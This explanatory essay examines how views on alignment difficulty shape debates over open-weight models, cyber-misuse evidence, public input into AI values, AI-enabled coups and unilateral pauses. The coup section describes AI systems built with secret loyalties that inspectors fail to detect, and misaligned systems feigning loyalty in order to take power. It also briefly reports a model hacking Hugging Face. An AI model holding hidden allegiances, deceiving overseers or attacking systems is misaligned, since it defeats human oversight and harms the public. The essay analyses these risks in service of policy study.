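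Someone who thinks alignment is easy still has to weigh the risk of catastrophic misuse against the risk that a small group gains lasting control. Suppose, for illustration, that these risks are 5% and 10% if the weights stay private, and 9% and 4% if they are published. Publishing then reduces the combined risk from 15% to 13%. If publishing instead raised the risk of misuse to 13%, the combined risk would be 17%, and keeping the weights private would be better. None of these figures depends on how hard alignment is, so two people who both think it is easy can disagree about publishing because one is more afraid of criminals and terrorists and the other is more afraid of companies and governments.

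People may also disagree about whether defense can keep up with attack. If everyone has the same model, the maintainers of a program can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Defending against a new pathogen is harder because, even if a model designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to manufacture and distribute it. Someone could therefore reasonably support open release of a model that is good at programming but oppose it for one that is good at biology.

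### LeCun's case for openness

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who used to work at Meta, is one of the best-known defenders of open release. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a speech LeCun gave at the United Nations in June 2026. He argued that AI assistants will soon supply most of the information people see, and that every assistant is biased. He expects cultural diversity and democracy to suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants. In his view, people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

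Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model alone, so LeCun promotes Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train an open model together. Each would keep its own data and share only the numbers its part of the training produced. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to a particular language, population or set of values.

LeCun called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the 15th century. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports similar remarks at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, where he accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. He considered it arrogant to think that only a few people can control AI. He also said that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those.

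This argument depends almost not at all on how difficult alignment is. LeCun is confident mainly because he has a low opinion of current systems, and he does not claim that much more powerful ones would be easy to align. He told the UN that large language models are "not very smart" outside coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and that human-level AI will take much longer than two or three years. If he is right, publishing the weights of today's models would not release a superintelligence. But his new company is working on a different kind of AI that he expects to go further, and this reasoning would not apply to a very capable system of that kind. To defend publishing its weights, he would need another argument, perhaps that such systems are easy to align.

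LeCun's exception for coding is a problem for his view of misuse. Building an exploit is a coding task, and a computer can check whether the exploit works, so by his own account current models could be very good at hacking. His argument about culture and democracy does not depend on how well models can hack, and someone could accept that argument and still want to keep the best hacking models private.

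### How far open models are behind

Open models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the public release of each open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a general index of capability.

| Open model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
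| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, was still the best open model on December 3. Its lag, which grows every day until a better open model appears, had reached 93 days. The best American open model was Ergo, published on December 1. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger.

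Chinese developers now supply most of the open models that people use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but the traffic figures come from OpenRouter.

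The gap in hacking ability may be somewhat wider. AISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so this result does not show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

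AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that open models were catching up. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The tests differ, so this does not show that the gap has widened again. Both results suggest that defenders with access to the best closed models have only about half a year to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

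### How much misuse open weights add

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology. A dangerous ability in an open model doesn't by itself show that publishing the model did harm, because people might have found the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research could not settle how large the marginal risk was. They also saw benefits in openness, including more competition, more transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power.

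*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk of publishing model weights. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, assesses the existing defenses, presents evidence of the risk that publishing the weights adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. None of these steps depends on how hard alignment is, because the method deals with harm that people cause deliberately.

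A test from autumn 2026 provides some of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues found lacking. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the update reaches users, so an attacker can work out from a fix what flaw it repairs and attack people who do not have it yet. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. One exploit could steal files from a user who only visited a website.

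In terms of the six steps, the threat is a criminal who sets up such a website. Skilled attackers could already study fixes in this way, but the open model makes the work cheap and reduces the skill it takes. Browser makers could respond by getting updates to users sooner. The test doesn't show how many criminals would use the method or whether they could have got the same help from a closed model. Lambert (2026) also points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack.

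Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to settle the matter by looking at actual harm. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, and some commentators warned of disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level. More than a month after its weights became public, he saw little evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked.

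"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. Lambert still largely stood by his view, but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The wave is weak evidence about open models, because people also use closed models to find flaws, and disclosing a flaw is often the first step toward fixing it. A month or two is also a short time to look for harm, since criminals need time to plan attacks and victims may not notice them at once.

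Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model hacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can.

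Marginal risk also depends on which open models are already available. Ergo probably added little to what criminals could do, because the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for almost four weeks. Amazon could reasonably use this as a defense, as could every developer whose open model is slightly behind the best one. By this measure, nearly all the added risk comes from the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability, so restrictions on other developers would achieve little.

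Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models of the near future might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and looked for other ways to obtain the benefits of openness. Their case also depends little on alignment difficulty, because a very capable model could be too dangerous to publish even if it did whatever its user asked. Their warning was about models that did not exist yet, so it is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that little had been shown with the models of early 2024. The Firefox test gives Seger and colleagues some support on hacking, but it is not evidence about biological weapons.

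### If alignment is hard

People who think alignment is very hard have a different objection, which is that each release spreads a system that nobody knows how to align and anyone can make more capable, making a later halt harder to enforce. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, which together have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, so it would fit at one byte per weight. The owner of such a cluster could use up the treaty's whole allowance for further training of an existing model in ten weeks to eight months, depending on how efficiently the chips ran, and then continue in secret. If Amazon had kept the weights private, the owner would not have had this model to train.

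Open release also limits how long a lead can be. A government cannot hold the lead Aschenbrenner wants while anyone can download a model only three months behind. An American ban on open release would not change this, since the best open models are Chinese.

However, if open models stay months behind closed ones, the first system that nobody can control will probably be closed. A person who expects that system to kill everyone has a stronger reason to stop the leading companies from training it than to stop others from publishing weaker models. Open release increases this danger indirectly by helping rivals catch up, which pressures the leaders to hurry.

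If alignment is hard, that is also a reason for some open release, because researchers outside the companies need models to study. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, including some work by its own Model Transparency team. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal processes, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without asking the developer for permission. This access is most valuable if a model can behave well while having bad intentions.

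Developers could provide much of this by giving selected researchers access to private weights, though developers would then choose who could look for faults. They could also wait a year or two before publishing models, when rivals would have less to gain from them. Pessimists such as MIRI would doubt that lessons from these older models carry over to stronger ones.

### Safety tests for open models

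In July 2026, as some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, Anthropic's chief executive published *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His primary concern was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He considered it irrelevant to that danger whether those governments published the weights.

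Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, partly because they might help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks and partly because they "may have serious alignment problems". Concern about alignment is therefore part of his position, alongside concerns about misuse and rivalry with authoritarian states. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) quotes these passages and objects that Anthropic is in effect advocating a ban on open models.

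For the most capable models, Iaso could be right even if the rule is the same for everyone. A closed model that could help build a weapon might pass a test because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous requests. An open model could pass only if it lacked the ability or if nobody could remove its safeguards, and AISI says no current approach guarantees safety. A test of alignment would treat open and closed models more equally, because a model that pursues the wrong goals is a problem whoever runs it. An optimist about alignment would expect open models to pass the alignment test and any failures to be due to misuse.

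The US government's position on open models has shifted. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported that on August 4 the administration told leading AI companies it would not test open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them in its voluntary cybersecurity tests. According to Mozilla, by September the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

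Testing an open model properly would mean removing its safeguards first, because some users will remove them. CAISI left the safeguards in place when it tested GLM-5.2, and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It also tested the model after Z.ai had published the weights, so a bad result could not have prevented the release.

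## Who decides what values AI systems follow

A safety test can show whether a model does what its developer intended, but not whether the developer should have been the one to choose. The better alignment works, the more that choice matters, because whoever directs reliably obedient AI systems can use all of their capabilities, while orders have little effect if alignment fails. Optimists about alignment therefore have more reason than pessimists to worry about power concentration, in which a small group uses its command of advanced AI to gain lasting control over others.

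Optimism about alignment led Seth Herd, who writes about the subject on the online forum LessWrong, to worry about who would control AI. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he recommended building AI that follows its operator's instructions rather than its own good values, because developers would not have to solve ethics before launching it and the operator could tell it to stop. He admitted that this would worsen struggles over who gives the instructions. By August 2024, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd thought people could probably make AI carry out one person's intentions, but he was "not sure" he wanted to keep helping with that project until he had thought through the consequences. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* similarly predicts that researchers will learn how to train AI on tasks too hard for people to supervise, and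 then considers which risks would remain if AI obeyed faithfully.

### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a leader take power without persuading anyone to help. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can limit what a ruler does by refusing to cooperate. AI that outperforms top human experts and can control robots could replace all these people, if the leader commanded enough of it. In the past, a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

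The authors describe three ways to gain such command, and each assumes something different about alignment.

| Route | How it works | What it assumes about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A leader gets AI soldiers and officials that put the leader's orders first | Developers can make AI obey a chosen person, even in a crisis |
| Secret loyalty | An insider builds a hidden allegiance into AI that others then deploy | The insider can instill a lasting goal, and inspectors cannot find it |
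| Exclusive access | A few people have sole use of the best AI for hacking, strategy or weapons design | AI does the tasks its users set |

One of their scenarios combines all three. In 2030, the US government puts all advanced AI development under a single director, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The military's inspectors fail to detect it because the project's technology is far ahead of theirs. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House.

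The director needs very good alignment, since his hidden goal must survive each time one generation of AI designs the next. But he also needs alignment to be hard to verify. Secret loyalty is therefore most dangerous if developers learn to instill goals before anyone learns to inspect them. Better training methods would make his plan easier unless they came with better interpretability tools, which would make it harder.

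Forethought says its analysis does not depend on whether alignment works. People might still attempt a coup if misaligned AI systems fooled them by pretending to be loyal, and the coup could succeed until the systems took power for themselves. This argument holds for coup attempts, but a lasting human dictatorship requires systems that keep obeying. Few people would attempt a coup with systems that were obviously misaligned.

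A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argues that if AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed them power, that would be evidence that alignment was working. It adds, however, that a person attempting a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily have other people watch it, which would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take over. A pessimist about alignment therefore has a reason to prevent coups even if they doubt that any human dictator would stay in charge.

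### Whether alignment should come first

The opposing view, which fits Soares's position, is that if alignment is hard, AI systems won't follow anyone's values unless researchers solve it, so arguing about whose values to choose can wait.

The order of priorities depends strongly on how difficult alignment is. Suppose, for illustration, that if alignment works, there is a 20% chance that a small group seizes lasting power, and that this would be as bad as a failure of alignment. The last two columns show how much the total risk would fall from halving each danger alone.

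| Chance that alignment works | Total risk | Gain from halving the chance that alignment fails | Gain from halving the chance of a power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24% | 2 points | 9.5 points |
| 80% | 36% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 60% | 20 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 92% | 36 points | 1 point |

Halving the chance that alignment fails does as much good as halving the chance that a small group seizes power once alignment works, provided the two chances are equal. If alignment failure is the less likely of the two, halving the chance of a power grab does more good. This comparison assumes that both dangers are equally easy to halve, which may be false. Someone who considers dictatorship much better than extinction would give alignment more weight.

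One reply is that much of the work serves both purposes. Forethought recommends that independent auditors search models for hidden objectives, that companies keep records of how their staff use AI, and that security measures apply even to senior executives. An auditor who can find a loyalty that an executive planted in a model is also more likely to find a bad goal that arose by accident. Outsiders are more likely to notice either danger if they know what a company's unreleased models can do.

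The remedies conflict in two areas, though. One is whether to centralize AI development. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Someone who fears misalignment may want centralization, because a few monitored projects are easier to stop than many. Aschenbrenner's national project, for example, would put one government in the director's position in the scenario.

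Preventing coups and preventing misalignment can also place conflicting demands on an AI's obedience. To block a coup, a military AI must sometimes refuse an order that a general insists is legal. But many researchers who worry about misalignment want systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown from their operators. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues against making this absolute, because each generation of technology has reduced the number of supporters a ruler needs. A possible compromise is a system that refuses to take part in a coup but never resists being switched off or retrained. This works only if someone oversees the developer, because whoever controls the retraining could remove the refusals.

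Another reply is that postponing the question lets companies settle it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, which describes a 2023 experiment, acknowledges that a small number of developers primarily set the values of AI models and that the public has little chance to contribute. Forethought adds that powerful people have more reason to accept limits now, before they know who will be in a position to seize control. A pessimist about alignment can accept these points without trying to settle every question about values, because rules that AI should obey the law and never help anyone build secret loyalties into AI systems leave most moral disagreements open.

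### What companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, tested whether the public could write a constitution, the set of written principles that Constitutional AI uses for training. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI, matching the sample to the population by age, gender, income and geography. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes in total. Each had to cast at least 30 votes, if that many were available, before adding a rule. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

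They then used the votes to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. A statement's score was the estimated chance that a random member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the same chance for the other group, so a large group could not outvote a small one. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, well below the effective cutoff of 0.723. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

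About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, and its rules more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

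Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the models to resolve conflicts between principles. Alignment difficulty limits this kind of democracy, because people who vote on written rules influence a model only if training makes it follow those rules.

OpenAI also began asking for public input in 2023. According to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Many teams found that people's opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which could skew the results. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported. But every session it held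 included a small group who felt strongly that developers should never restrict certain answers, and the majority outvoted them.

OpenAI followed this with a larger test of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion, because OpenAI had trained the model on data about human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

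OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside. The company said it would be less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users cannot override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

OpenAI's staff still write the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from many departments approve the final text, with public feedback as one of several inputs. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models would still need such rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. It also wants its models to follow a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users, rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative.

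OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganized the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's account in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users give instructions within them. At Anthropic, too, employees led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026.

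These experiments are consultations, since the companies decided what to do with the results. They can make a model's ordinary behavior more acceptable to the public, but they offer little protection against a coup. A published constitution, even one the public had voted on, would not stop an executive willing to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

### Critics who start from accountability

Many people want public control of AI for reasons that don't depend on how hard alignment is. When CIP announced its work with Anthropic, it argued that public input is crucial because generative AI will shape how huge numbers of people work and communicate, which would be true even if alignment were trivial.

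Other critics reject the whole discussion of superintelligence. In March 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems. They argued that the letter's warnings about powerful digital minds were hype, and that the real harms come from what companies are already doing. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices.

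Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, use social media to show how an AI system can cause harm by doing what its owner wants. Social media companies design their algorithms to promote posts that attract likes, comments and shares, which keeps users on the site and earns money from advertising. The algorithms also divide people into hostile camps, and Hou and Green cite attacks on minorities in Myanmar as a possible consequence. Aligning these algorithms more closely with the companies would not help. Hou and Green are also wary of letting governments choose the values, since AI that aligns people with their government would strengthen autocracies.

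Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment can't fully explain people's policy views. If they did, people who see little danger of misaligned superintelligence would resist strict rules for AI companies, but Gebru and her co-authors dismiss that danger and still want strict rules. Difficulty may still explain disagreements among people who are mainly worried about catastrophe.

### One ruler or many

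Herd and the LessWrong user cousin_it debated who should control obedient AI in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). They privately exchanged drafts over a month, with about ten rounds of revisions. They published when both were ready to stop, although they still disagreed.

cousin_it argues that people usually suffer more when their rulers have more power over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so the difference cannot lie in his character. A ruler with advanced AI would not need to exploit anyone's labor, but cousin_it finds this no comfort, because the early United States did not need Native Americans' labor either. Such a ruler would also choose an AI that never objected, and its flattery could make other people seem less and less important. If several rulers competed, those who spent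 the least on ordinary people would probably win.

He would rather have many people own AI. If someone designed a virus in a basement, someone else's AI could find a cure, and governments with larger systems could detect larger weapons. Ordinary people could also use their own AI to resist the powerful, which is one of the hopes behind open release.

Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that history shows only how rulers act when they have rivals to fear. Someone with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals could safely be generous, and Herd expects most people to become kinder in that position. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the individuals most likely to gain control. If most people had AI that could invent new weapons or build still stronger AI, he expects someone would eventually use it to cause enormous destruction. Preventing this would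 require surveillance of everyone, which would itself concentrate power. He applies this argument only to AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and favors wide access to weaker models.

Herd's case is stronger if a single attacker can overwhelm everyone else. Suppose that each person who controls such an AI has an independent 1% chance of using it to try to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one person tries is about 5% with five people and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with 100. But if the other 99 can usually stop the attacker, as cousin_it expects, most of these attempts would fail. Much of the debate therefore depends on whether defense can keep up with attack.

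The evidence about rulers is weaker. Nobody in cousin_it's examples had the complete security that Herd describes, so the examples neither refute nor support Herd's view that such security improves people. Herd acknowledges great uncertainty. One commenter objected that comfort often makes people complacent, and that a ruler who never faced hardship might never feel a need to become more moral.

Herd's optimism about alignment made him worry about who controls AI, but his remaining doubts lead him to favor concentrating that control, because every additional group racing to build superintelligence might build a misaligned one. In a footnote, he writes that he would be undecided between concentrating control and spreading it if severe misalignment were not a concern. cousin_it could share Herd's doubts and still favor spreading control, because he considers the danger from all-powerful rulers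 much more certain.

Both would prefer that nobody build such AI, or that developers give it good values instead of making it obey particular people. Herd later wrote that their main points were compatible, because one warned against giving AI to an elite and the other against giving everyone an AI that could take over the world. Another commenter suggested keeping the present arrangement, in which companies sell wide access but block dangerous uses, while making the system much harder for anyone to seize and letting the public choose the restrictions. Companies would have to give up the final say they have kept in every experiment so far, and the restrictions would hold only if alignment were good enough.

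## Why people with similar estimates support different policies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon quit his job as a researcher at Anthropic, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His colleague Evan Hubinger, also a researcher, publicly agreed with him that AI might kill everyone, but stayed and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Neither was confident that people could control such systems, so a disagreement about alignment is unlikely to explain why only Coxon left.

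From October to December, a wider group argued about the same question of whether a careful company should stop building advanced AI if its rivals will not. Most of them took the risk of extinction seriously. Few gave numbers, so the comparison is rough, but it is fairly close to comparing people who are equally concerned and support different policies.

By then, many people at the AI companies accepted that development might have to slow. Anthropic had asked in June for a way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported its warning that a company slowing down alone could let less cautious ones get ahead. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI, according to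 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The autumn dispute was about what to do until such a framework exists.

### Plan A, Plan C and stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander began the dispute with *Against SURA*. He coined the acronym, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the three demands Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters. The first is that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. The second is that employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors. The third is that countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others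 to race on.

Alexander contrasts this with two plans. Plan A, a global pause, takes its name from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July. Under it, the United States and China would temporarily pause frontier research together while the industry built safeguards. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the project's Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor.

Plan C is for a world without a global pause. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it in four steps:

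1. The safety-minded companies widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They turn all their effort to making one system safe.
4. They release that system at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen, so he expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from Plan C. Preparing for Plan A requires public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying a treaty, while preparing for Plan C requires AI companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. He thinks that if careful people resign, careful companies stop developing AI and the political campaign then fails, careless companies will be in the lead. He also thinks that companies make a global pause less likely if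 they stop unilaterally.

Scott Alexander has often had to distinguish a mutual pause from a unilateral one. In his comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models at the same time, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead.

### What stopping alone assumes

On Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks unilateral stopping makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of these assumptions:

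- Alignment is close to hopeless, at least under the conditions of Plan C.
- Racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences.
- Racing uses up valuable time.
- Resignations help to raise awareness and bring about a pause.

Only the first is about alignment difficulty, and even that one leaves room for people who think alignment is feasible with more time. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it combines with beliefs about rivals and about politics. Let p be the chance of a global pause if a careful company carries on, and A the chance that humanity survives if the pause happens. If there is no pause, let C be the chance of survival with the careful company still in the race, and B the chance without it. Stopping alone is better if it raises the chance of a global pause by more than

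(1 − p)(C − B) / (A − B)

The numerator is what the world loses if the careful company drops out and the race continues, and the denominator is what it gains if dropping out produces a pause. With p at 10%, the answers vary widely.

| Case | A: global pause | C: race with the careful company | B: race without it | How much stopping must raise the chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk, rivals much worse | 80% | 40% | 30% | 18 points |
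| Moderate risk, rivals about as good | 80% | 40% | 39% | about 2 points |
| Nearly hopeless without a pause | 50% | 5% | 3% | about 4 points |

The people in the first two rows agree that humanity has a 40% chance under Plan C and agree about what a global pause would achieve, but they differ about the rivals. To justify a company's exit, one would therefore need to believe that it could transform world politics, and the other only that it would help a little. Extreme pessimism also makes stopping easier to justify, as Alexander argues, but in this example it does so no more than the belief that companies differ little.

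Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely and that Plan C matters, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He is very uncertain whether alignment is hopeless under Plan C and respects people who think it is. But he thinks that loud resignations obviously work and that advancing AI's capabilities does use up time. Building something that might kill everyone also seems wrong to him, even though he does not generally judge actions by fixed rules. He adds that the list of four assumptions is incomplete. For example, superintelligence might be disastrous even if researchers solved alignment, which would be another reason to stop.

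Much of Mowshowitz's disagreement with Alexander is about how many people leave. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful person left every company. He thinks a few more departures would have an unclear effect and could help both plans, because the publicity helps the campaign for a pause and makes the companies more cautious. The two writers can therefore give one employee opposite advice while agreeing about what would happen if every careful employee left.

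### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, thinks Alexander chose a weak version of unilateral stopping to argue against. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would keep its staff by moving them to alignment and products. If its pause did not lead others to pause, it would resume training.

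The company would first define the pause for its own existing teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It would then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their work.

This changes the calculation because a failed attempt no longer removes the careful company from the race. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, the company pauses, gives up on the pause after a few months and rejoins with a smaller lead, making the chance of survival 38% instead of 30%. The pause is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a global pause by about 4 percentage points instead of 18. So someone could agree with Alexander about careless rivals and still favor Irving's plan.

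The plan's weakness is that the company must decide when to give up and resume. Rivals might announce pauses that exclude their most important work, or promise to pause next quarter. Alexander considers a promise to pause if others do easier to obtain than a pause. Irving objects that companies would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which they rarely do. His own plan requires the same kind of judgment, although a company that has already paused would have given its rivals something to respond to before having to make that judgment.

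### Who counts as the careful side

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds, though he says he has only medium confidence in his view. He had admired Alexander's writing from the 2010s because Alexander insisted that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. For example, Alexander had argued that people should prefer logical debate to violence or rhetoric because debate works better for whoever is right, while violence works equally well for both sides.

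By this standard, Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of what Alexander used to defend. The argument for it is that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good people, and that we should therefore build it before the bad ones do, but every competitor can make the same argument. Buterin thinks the polite version amounts to the same plan as the openly domineering one he finds among American technology entrepreneurs. He blames a shift in the Bay Area's AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, in which people seek safety through the victory of a trusted few instead of through terms that most of the world could accept. He also sympathizes with the Chinese and other companies that publish their models' weights.

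*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he had put cooperation first all along. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But if bargaining fails, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He hates war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he would like universal nuclear disarmament but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

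In one of Ben Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens forms a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another comparison, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would end human life, and a country builds that many to seize power before a worse country does.

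These comparisons differ on whether the careful side's own project endangers everyone. Ukraine's army can fight without risking human extinction, so it makes sense for it to continue as long as Ukraine's cause is better. If a careful company is likely to lose control of its system, it resembles Pace's militia or his second nuclear power, and its good intentions matter less. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more they will favor Pace's analogies over Alexander's. But someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with everyone's lives at all could side with Pace even if they think the risk is fairly low.

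### A critic who thinks there is time

Nicholas Decker also opposes a unilateral stop, but partly because he is less worried about the next few years. In an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, he argues that a self-interested AI would not kill everyone now because there are too few robots to keep it running afterward. Each new model has also needed far more computing power than the last, so he does not expect one to race ahead within hours. The two threats he considers realistic, though unlikely, are hacking that convinces the great powers they are at war and people using AI to make biological weapons. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a model that looks harmless in hindsight.

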